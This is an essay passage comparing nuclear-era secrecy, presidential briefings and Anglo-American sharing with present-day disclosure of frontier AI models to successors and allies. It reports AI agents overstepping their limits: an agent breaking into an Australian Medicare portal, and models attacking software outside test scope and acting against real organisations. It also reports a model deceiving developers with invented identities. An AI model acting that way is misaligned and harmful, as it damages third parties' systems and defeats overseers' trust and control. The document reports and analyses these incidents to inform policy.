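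Reviewers have responded well to Wellerstein's argument. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA official, finds a "strong case" that Truman misunderstood the targets. Ross calls the argument about the bombing rigorous, though he finds the chapters on 1945 to 1950 brisker. Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently and says he tries to be explicit about his interpretive leaps.

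Some of the evidence makes it harder to believe that Truman misunderstood. On 6 June Stimson told him he feared that the Air Force would leave Japan so thoroughly bombed out that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. That background could hardly have been anything but a city. On 21 July Truman heard Groves's report on the first test, which estimated an explosion equal to at least 15,000 tons of TNT. He may have known enough to work out that thousands of civilians would die and preferred not to. The documents do not settle whether he misunderstood or deceived himself, but a plain estimate of civilian deaths would have made both harder.

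### Would an earlier briefing have changed the outcome?

An earlier briefing would probably not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. A full account on 12 April would have given Truman 116 days before the bombing instead of 103, and Cirincione writes that Truman paid little attention to the programme until July. If Roosevelt had told him in January, Truman would have had about three more months, but no authority to change the plan until he became president.

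The people with authority over the bomb were not looking for a reason to stop. Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had never heard Roosevelt or any other responsible member of the government suggest that atomic energy should not be used in the war. *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Bernstein, 1995) likewise argues that using the bomb did not raise profound moral questions for policymakers before Hiroshima. American aircraft had already burned much of Tokyo, so an estimate of civilian deaths might not have changed Truman's mind.

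The choice of target and the timing of the second bomb were more open to change, and for both, what Stimson and Groves told Truman mattered more than when they told him. The committee that selected targets first met on 27 April, two days after the briefing. If Stimson and Groves had told Truman that the planners would be looking for cities, he could have objected before they drew up a list. His order of 10 August, which Marshall recorded on a memorandum from Groves, shows that he was willing to intervene once he knew what the bomb did. It said that nobody was to release the next bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. If this rule had applied from the start, Truman would have had to decide separately on Nagasaki after Hiroshima. He might still have approved the attack, since Japan had not surrendered.

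Truman also lost the benefit of Roosevelt's thinking about the postwar years. On 15 March Stimson had told Roosevelt that some advisers wanted the countries that had the bomb to keep it secret and others wanted international control. Stimson said the government must settle this before using the bomb, and Roosevelt agreed. Roosevelt died four weeks later, and Stimson had to start again with a president who had not heard of the project.

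### Eisenhower and Kennedy

Dwight Eisenhower learned about a new weapon before he took office as president. On 1 November 1952, three days before he was elected, the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device, which got much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, prepared a short account for Eisenhower, and the commission's secretary, Roy Snapp, took it to him at a golf club in Georgia on 11 November.

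Eisenhower read that the island used for the test had disappeared. He told Snapp that he saw no need for enough power to destroy everything. This briefing was better than Truman's because it came ten weeks before the inauguration, concentrated on one event and described the effect clearly. Eisenhower was also better prepared, having commanded NATO's forces in Europe.

Eisenhower learned about the hydrogen bomb in time to plan for it, but only after the government had tested it. Vannevar Bush, who had helped run the wartime atomic bomb project, had wanted to postpone the test so that the new president could decide whether to hold it. He thought the test would end the best chance of an agreement with the Soviet Union not to develop such weapons. Truman also looked into a delay, but the test went ahead on schedule. In 1954 Bush testified that it had been improper to present an incoming president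 with an accomplished fact for which he would then be responsible.

John F. Kennedy inherited a complete plan for nuclear war, which a military staff in Omaha had drawn up in 1960 and Eisenhower had approved in his last weeks in office. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Kennedy the main formal briefing on the plan on 13 September 1961, nearly eight months after his inauguration and during a crisis over Berlin.

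Lemnitzer described the forces, the targets and the expected damage. The plan's fourteen options differed mainly in how much time the forces would have to prepare, and therefore in how many weapons they could launch. He warned that leaving out any category of target would make the attack less effective. Kennedy learned a great deal about how the military would carry out the plan, but little about how he could fight a smaller war or stop one. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had been more useful on that point in July, when he warned Kennedy that the plan called for firing everything at once and made a more flexible course very difficult. The defence department was already revising the plan, and the next version, in 1962, gave the president more choices.

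Groves and Lemnitzer each briefed a president on a plan their own organisations had built and wanted to carry out. Both briefings contained a lot of accurate information, but neither officer had much reason to dwell on alternatives. A new leader therefore needs to hear from someone like Bundy, who understands the plan and has no stake in it.

### American rules on handovers

American law now requires much of what officials did by choice in 1952. The Presidential Transition Act of 1963 gives a president-elect offices, money and access to federal agencies. A 2004 law requires outgoing officials to prepare a detailed classified summary of specific operational threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force. The president-elect should receive it as soon as possible after the election. Congress passed the law after the 9/11 Commission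 criticised delays in the previous handover.

The 2004 law also lets candidates submit the names of transition staff for security clearances before the election, so that investigators can finish in time. Presidents and members of Congress don't need clearances, because their office gives them access to secrets, but their staff do. The vice president has been a member of the National Security Council by law since 1949, which makes it harder to keep one as uninformed as Truman was.

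These rules still depend on cooperation from both the outgoing administration and the incoming team. In 2020 the head of the General Services Administration, which releases transition funding, did not recognise Joe Biden as the apparent winner until 23 November, and his team could not work with agencies before then. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that both candidates can get help if neither has conceded within five days. In 2024 Donald Trump's team did not sign the agreement giving it access to agencies until late November, and it declined a separate agreement for government offices and funding.

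The bigger gap for AI is that these laws cover only a change of president, not a new agency director, new members of Congress or a new chief executive at a company. The classified summary can also contain only what the government knows, so it would omit a dangerous unreleased model unless the developer had told the government about it.

### New officials, legislators and executives

The next scheduled presidential handover is in January 2029, but the people who deal with AI developers are changing much sooner. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), left in February 2025, and CAISI changed leaders again in 2026. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company can withdraw the access that a new director inherits. The test reports may be in the files, but the director also needs to know what each company has promised, which questions it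 has refused to answer and which results the testers doubt.

In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Because the post is new, Clayton has no predecessor to brief him. He already has access to the government's secrets, but CAISI, the NSA and several companies each hold part of the information he needs. Somebody has to collect it, and only the companies can say what their unreleased models do.

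A new Congress takes office in January 2027. Bills the old one has not passed, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, will lapse, and some members who received briefings in 2026 will leave. The new members may arrive just as Anthropic decides whether to extend its six-week delay. No transition law requires anyone to tell them why the company delayed the model or what evidence would justify releasing it.

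Leadership can change even faster inside a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mira Murati and then Emmett Shear replaced him, but Altman returned within five days and most of the board left. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. New directors have a right to ask for information, but they can't ask about a model or an incident they have never heard of.

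A new chief executive could also inherit a finished model that a predecessor had decided not to release. OpenAI, for instance, was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November 2026. With competitors catching up and investors impatient, a successor who did not know the test results behind the decision might think it too cautious and release the model.

### What a handover file should contain

The 2004 law is a partial model for AI because it requires a summary of threats, operations and pending decisions. The rest of this list is inferred from the cases.

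| Contents | Why the cases suggest it |
|---|---|
| What the capability can do, how sure the testers are, and who else could soon match it | Stimson warned that the American lead would not last |
| Expected harm to people, in numbers | Neither paper of April 1945 estimated deaths |
| What will happen, and when, if the successor does nothing | The bombing of Japan went ahead under existing plans |
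| Choices still open, and the last date for each | The 1952 test was over before Eisenhower heard of it |
| Incidents and unsolved problems | Groves admitted the difficulties with the plutonium bomb |
| Promises to others, and who else knows | The United States needed British consent to use the bomb |
| Serious objections from inside the organisation | The Franck Report questioned the plan to use the bomb |
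| People to consult who did not design the plan | Bundy told Kennedy what Lemnitzer's briefing played down |

The file should begin with a page on pending decisions. It can leave out the training method, because a successor who needs it can ask the engineers. Its writers should update it after each major evaluation or incident. A file last updated in June 2026 would have missed the tests that alarmed AI employees in November.

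Before taking over, a likely successor should know that the capability exists and which decisions are coming. A president can die and a board can dismiss a chief executive without notice, so a deputy may have no transition period. Telling one more person adds little risk of a leak when many already know the secret. Roosevelt's officials, for example, had briefed seven members of Congress on the bomb before Truman became vice president.

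Whoever briefs the successor should also ask them to repeat the main points. Stimson left his conversation with Truman on 24 July believing that they had agreed on a matter of long-term strategy, while Truman wrote that they had agreed to spare women and children. Stimson could have corrected any misunderstanding nearly two weeks before Hiroshima by asking Truman to describe the target.

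## Should allies be told?

The clause about British consent in Groves's memorandum to Truman came from an agreement with Britain, which had once been ahead of the United States in nuclear research. In the fifteen years after that agreement, the two governments shared their nuclear knowledge, stopped, and started again. Their history is the fullest evidence of what the holder of a dangerous capability gains and loses by telling an ally.

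### Britain shares first

In July 1941 George Thomson's MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and could be ready in time to affect the war. Britain sent the committee's findings to Washington, where Briggs locked them in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant discovered this on a visit in late August and urged Lawrence and other American physicists to take the bomb seriously. Bush received the conclusions by another route and took them to Roosevelt on 9 October. Two days later Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly.

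British officials were slow to accept the American offer to collaborate on the atomic bomb, because they thought they were ahead and doubted that the United States, then still at peace, could keep the secret. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early lead was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to offer.

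He was too late to get good terms. Bush and Conant now estimated that Americans were doing about 90% of the work, and suspected that Britain wanted to use the results in its industry after the war. At the end of 1942 Roosevelt approved a rule that Britain would receive only information it could use during the war. In practice, the rule excluded Britain from bomb design and from one of the main methods of separating uranium.

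The restriction hurt both sides. British and Canadian scientists in Montreal could not get enough uranium and heavy water, because American contracts had claimed Canada's supplies. The British stopped sending their own results and considered building a bomb alone, but could not afford it in wartime. The Americans lost access to experienced physicists when they were short of them.

### The promises of 1943 and 1944

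Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the exchange, and they signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell a third party about it without the other's consent. Britain let the president decide what commercial benefit it would receive after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the exchange, which was full for research but limited for the design and operation of large plants.

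About twenty scientists from Britain then joined Los Alamos, including Peierls, Frisch and the explosives expert William Penney. At a meeting of the committee on 4 July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the bomb on Japan.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire agreeing that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt's copy was misfiled among naval papers, apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic bomb project, meant ship's equipment. After his death, American officials had to ask the British for a copy.

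### A law written without knowledge of the promises

On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, and it put tight controls on weapons data. It made no exception for Britain. McMahon and his colleagues did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which the administration had not disclosed to them. According to Churchill, McMahon later said that there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the agreement.

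McMahon may have been too generous to his colleagues, because Britain might have lost much of the exchange even if Congress had known everything. Early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Montreal, confessed to passing secrets to it. The executive was also backing away from its promises. In April Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had never meant to commit the United States to helping Britain build an atomic plant.

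The senators learned of the wartime agreements in May 1947, when Dean Acheson of the State Department described them to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, two leading Republicans, were appalled that a foreign government could veto the use of an American weapon. They wanted the veto removed before Congress voted on aid to Europe, which Britain badly needed.

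In January 1948 the two governments and Canada replaced the Quebec terms with a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement rather than a treaty. Britain gave up its veto, and the United States gained the whole uranium output of the Belgian Congo for two years and a claim on ore already stored in Britain. In return, the United States offered information on nine topics, none of them weapons design, but Britain was disappointed by how little it received. Talks on a fuller partnership collapsed in 1950 after the arrest of Fuchs, who had kept spying from a senior post in Britain.

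### Did the cut-off slow Britain's bomb?

British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one off Australia on 3 October 1952, 69 months later. The Americans had needed 35 months from the creation of the Manhattan Engineer District to their first test. Britain probably took longer mostly because it lacked money and materials after the war. Penney and his colleagues had learned a lot about bomb design at Los Alamos, but they knew less about making plutonium on a large scale, which the Quebec Agreement had kept largely closed to them even during the war. The McMahon Act must have delayed the British bomb, but nobody can say by how much.

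Exclusion probably delayed a British bomb, but it also gave ministers a reason to build one, because they did not want to depend on an ally that could stop cooperating whenever it chose. The United States gained some security, because Fuchs had less new American work to pass on after 1946. But it also paid for research that Britain was repeating, and gave up any claim to guide the British programme.

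Britain's loss of its veto over American use of the bomb mattered in late 1950, when Truman told reporters that using it in Korea was under consideration. Attlee flew to Washington, where Truman privately assured him that he would consult Britain first, but the published statement promised only to keep Attlee informed.

Full exchange resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. Eisenhower asked Congress to amend the law. He signed the amendment on 2 July, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The agreement covers weapons design and submarine reactors, and is still in force. The amended law allowed only allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own to receive design information. Britain qualified by developing its own weapons, which the earlier policy had discouraged.

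The 1958 agreement lasted longer than those of 1943 and 1944, largely because Congress had changed the law to permit it. Roosevelt's secret promises could commit his own officials but not Congress, which didn't know about them. Because the promises were secret, nobody in Congress could cite them to argue for a British exception when the original law was being written.

### What the UK's AI testers receive

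Britain has no leading AI developer of its own and again relies on American work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In April 2024 it also agreed with its American counterpart, later renamed CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, the two had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

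AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. AISI did not disclose when it got access to the model or on what terms.

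More is public about the terms for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI received the model before release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. On 28 September, a few weeks after the release, AISI published its finding that the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

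On 1 December AISI published results from a harder test, which used a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

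Britain was able to act on these results. The prime minister received them before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect any system that does not need the internet. An ally can give such advice early only if it has early access to test the model.

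### Does the American framework restrict sharing?

In September 2026 AISI's access looked much less secure. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

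Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, from AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because in June the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two earlier models.

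The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

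The administration finished a framework for frontier models in August under Executive Order 14409 but kept it secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. That does not forbid a developer from showing the model to the British government afterwards. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments as a question outsiders could not answer.

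The best later evidence is indirect. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November, so the framework does not seem to ban sharing completely, at least with Britain. It might still require American testing first, or a separate approval for each country. It is therefore unknown whether the framework restricts sharing, and there is even less evidence about allies other than Britain.

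### A model in Medicare's portal

Australia learned about an unreleased American model because the model had broken into one of its websites. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

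Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November show that the news travelled slowly. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
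| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it started after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It then took 29 days to tell Australia. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and ordered an investigation that would also examine why the government had not noticed the intrusion itself. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent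 hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

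### What a developer owes a state its model has entered

Australia had a much stronger claim to be told than an ally that only wants to test a model. The flaw was in Australia's own system, and Australia could not repair it without knowing about it. Telling Australia could help prevent someone else from doing harm through the same flaw, and the portal stayed open for another 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. The risk was small, because OpenAI would be describing the flaw to the system's owner and could keep its training methods private.

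An early message could have named the portal, described what the agent seemed to have done and listed what OpenAI still did not know. OpenAI had a huge number of runs to check, and waiting for more facts does protect the recipient from false alarms, but a false alarm here would have taken up a few days of some staff's time. A developer also owes the state the agent's logs, so that investigators can check its claim that no patient records were touched, and an explanation of whether the model could do the same thing elsewhere.

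The notice has to reach someone who can act. An e-mail to a public inbox only technically notified Australia, and Services Australia then spent four more days confirming the flaw. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job is to understand such models, heard nine days after the e-mail, so the British institute it shares research with could not have learned of the incident from it any sooner. Developers should tell the national cyber agency as well as the system's owner, but governments also need to publish a contact that someone monitors at night.

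It is harder to decide when to tell the public. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to discuss the breach publicly without mutual agreement, and ministerial staff worried that the company would announce it first. A state can fairly ask for time to repair its systems, but it should not have a permanent veto over publication, because other organisations may run the same software and a government that missed an intrusion has its own reasons to keep quiet.

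### How widely to share

One reason to tell allies before anything goes wrong is that they can test the models too. The American centre, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If developers showed models only to CAISSI, fewer people would examine them and the public would learn less. A second institute can also catch the first one's mistakes.

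The other benefit of telling allies is trust. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the June order strengthened other governments' ambitions for AI systems of their own. An article in Lawfare argues similarly that buyers may turn to Chinese models if they can suddenly lose access to American ones. It reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights reached roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI services. Much of that growth came before June and may be due more to price, so it does not show that the order drove customers away. But in 1947 Britain responded to being excluded from American nuclear work by deciding to build its own atomic bomb, much as Brookings expects other governments to respond now.

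The case against telling allies is that each additional state could leak the secret or use the capability itself. If 50 people already know about a model, at the 1% annual leak rate assumed earlier, adding 30 testers in one allied country raises the chance of a leak within a year from 39% to 55%. Adding 30 in each of five countries raises it to 87%. The NCSC, which works closely with AISI, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so a report written to help defenders could also interest people who break into foreign networks.

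Testing can cause harm even if nobody leaks anything. AISI disclosed that during one of its own cyber evaluations, which covered seven models and 122 runs, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had tightened the security of its tests by the start of October, and later that month it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack outside software. A less experienced institute might have missed the incident or hidden it.

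These risks depend heavily on what the ally receives. A tester can run a model on the developer's servers without holding its weights, and report what the model does without knowing how the developer trained it. The Quebec Agreement drew a similar line between information about research and information about production plants. For most allies, a warning about the capability and early test results from an institute they trust would do more good than a copy of the model. One capable institute testing for several countries would also involve fewer people than five separate ones. The US government can reasonably ask for a short head start to repair its own systems, but an open-ended one leaves allies exposed to the same attackers.

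Allies also need to know how far they can rely on a promise of access. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes was public, unlike the Quebec Agreement, but no law backed it, so it did not stop the White House from asking companies to withhold models two years later. Congress could give such an arrangement a firmer legal basis, as it did in 1958, but it would first need to know what the administration has already promised or forbidden. Several senators had to write to the administration to ask about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

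## What should rivals be told, and what should be kept from them?

In 1944 the Soviet Union was an American ally, but many officials expected it to become a rival after Germany's defeat. Roosevelt and Churchill shared the secret of the atomic bomb with each other and kept it from Stalin. Niels Bohr, who had joined the British team, thought they should tell Stalin while he was still an ally.

### Bohr's appeal

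Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and first heard of the project in England. In a 1964 lecture, which Meade (2023) reproduces in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer described Bohr's view of the problem. Bohr was confident that, as things stood, the alliance with Moscow would break down after the war, and he expected an arms race to follow. He also thought that bombs would become easier to make, so the American lead would not last.

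Bohr warned in a memorandum of 3 July 1944 that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the atomic bomb (quoted in his open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN*, 1950). He thought only an agreement on control could prevent this, and that it would have to open every major industrial and military plant to inspection. He knew the Soviet government would find that very hard to accept. He thought Stalin was more likely to accept it if the Americans and British consulted him early, as an ally whose country Germany had invaded, than if he first heard of the bomb when it was ready.

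Bohr wanted to tell Stalin that the atomic bomb project existed and invite him to discuss its consequences, without handing over technical details at that stage. This was a much smaller disclosure than his critics feared, but he explained it badly. Oppenheimer remarked that even very wise men could easily fail to know what Bohr was talking about. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 was a failure.

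Roosevelt seemed more receptive. Bohr wrote to Churchill that the president saw "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" in the project (the Nuclear Museum reproduces the letter). He had heard this through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. Roosevelt also received Bohr warmly in August. But when Roosevelt met Churchill at Hyde Park in September, they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). Bohr had asked them to tell only one ally, in confidence.

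Days later, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush that Frankfurter had come to him worried about how the project would be handled after the war. Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter meant (Bush, 1944, *Bush's Memo of Conference*). Bohr and Frankfurter had reached the president, but they could not tell what he thought.

### The Interim Committee changes its advice

At the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May 1945, Oppenheimer proposed that countries freely exchange information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the Nuclear Museum. Byrnes objected that if Stalin heard about the bomb even in general terms, he would ask to join the partnership. The committee sided with Byrnes, and on 6 June Stimson told Truman that it wanted to keep the bomb secret until the United States had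 used it on Japan. According to Atomic Archive, a meeting with industrialists had convinced the members that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building production plants.

On 16 June the committee's scientific panel advised the opposite. Compton and his three colleagues recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that the Americans had made considerable progress and might use atomic weapons in this war. They also wanted to ask those countries how to cooperate. The committee then partly reversed itself and recommended that Truman give the Russians general information before the United States used a bomb.

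On 4 July, Stimson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945) that if Truman said nothing about the bomb at the coming conference and it was used within weeks, frankness among the three allies might be badly damaged. He suggested that if Stalin was frank on other matters, Truman could tell him that the Americans were developing atomic fission for war and would soon try to use a weapon, and that if it worked, the allies should discuss how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for more, Truman could refuse for the time being.

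### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Truman told Stalin much less than that. After the session of 24 July, he mentioned a new weapon "of unusual destructive force". Stalin answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. There is no official record of the conversation, but the State Department has collected accounts by Truman, Byrnes, Churchill and Truman's chief of staff, William Leahy. In Byrnes's version, Truman also said the weapon was a bomb that the United States would use very soon unless Japan surrendered. Truman did not mention atomic energy or suggest talks in any of the four accounts.

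By then Truman had less reason to be open. The success of the first test on 16 July had reduced his need for Soviet help against Japan, and his advisers were no longer sure they wanted it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Stimson had also become more cautious. On 21 July he gave Truman a paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, in which he doubted that any system of control could work with a police state as a leading member. He advised going slowly on disclosure and using the American lead to press for free speech in the Soviet Union. Truman read it and said he agreed.

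Churchill watched Truman's conversation with Stalin from about five yards away, and Truman told him afterwards that Stalin "never asked a question". Truman wrote on the back of a photograph, now in the Truman Library, that Stalin "did not know what I was talking about". But Stalin had learned of the project through Soviet espionage three years before Truman did, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. Truman then told his staff not to release the public announcement of the bomb before 2 August, the day he left Germany (Prologue's *Release When Ready*, 2005). He therefore did not have to discuss it with Stalin in person.

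### Stimson's proposal of September 1945

Seven weeks after advising Truman to go slowly, Stimson advised him to approach Moscow at once. In his covering letter to the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he explained that he no longer hoped to use the bomb as leverage to change Soviet society. He thought the Soviet government would resent a demand for such change, making an agreement less likely.

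Stimson proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, go directly to the Soviet Union with an offer. The Americans would stop improving and making bombs if the British and Soviets did the same. They might also lock up their existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one unless all three agreed. The three could exchange knowledge of civilian uses of atomic energy. He wanted to leave smaller countries out at first because he thought the Soviets would not take an international debate seriously.

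He admitted that this was a gamble. The Russians might start producing bombs "a little sooner than they would otherwise". But he thought that whether they took four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they were cooperative partners when they succeeded. If the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own.

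Stimson based much of this on the maxim that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". That is weak evidence about Stalin, and in July Stimson had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the Soviet government. His argument about the arms race was better, because it required only that Stalin react to a threat, not that he be trustworthy.

Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson at the War Department, supported the plan after a cabinet meeting on 21 September (*Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*). James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Stimson's offer began with limits on weapons rather than instructions for making them,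 but opponents could easily present it as giving the secret away. Truman had told Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence", but on 3 October he told Congress that he would begin talks with Britain and Canada, and did not mention the Soviet Union.

### Could candour have changed anything?

Stalin already knew about the project, so telling him that it existed would have revealed almost nothing new. Truman could have suspected this, because Groves's memorandum in April had mentioned Russian spying. A warning would hardly have started an arms race either, since the Soviet Union already had a small bomb programme and would soon have a strong reason to expand it after Hiroshima.

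Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so he would have learned little about it from an honest statement. He would have learned something about American intentions, which his spies could not report as easily, and he could have checked the statement against what he already knew. Truman instead made a vague remark, and Stalin knew enough to see that his ally was still hiding the main fact.

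This probably would not have prevented the arms race. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and he would probably have wanted his own bomb however Truman had told him about the American one. Bohr's plan also required inspection inside the Soviet Union, which Stalin's government was unlikely to allow. At most, candour could plausibly have started negotiations earlier and reduced distrust somewhat. That is a small gain, but the message Stimson drafted on 4 July would have carried little risk. The main risks were diplomatic, such as a Soviet demand to take part or a faster Soviet entry into the war with Japan, which the Soviet Union joined on 8 August anyway.

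The case for telling Stalin about the bomb was strongest in 1944. By September 1945 the United States had used it twice without warning him, and any offer would have looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's technical history of the bomb project, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. Anyone in Moscow could therefore read about how the project had worked while the American cabinet argued about approaching the Soviet government.

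Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report in 1944 and supported publishing it, despite his record on secrecy. He expected that once the United States had used the bomb, reporters would press for details and thousands of scientists would return to universities wanting to talk about their work. Once the report was published, they could discuss whatever was in it, but Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked prosecution. The public and Congress would also need some facts to debate atomic policy.

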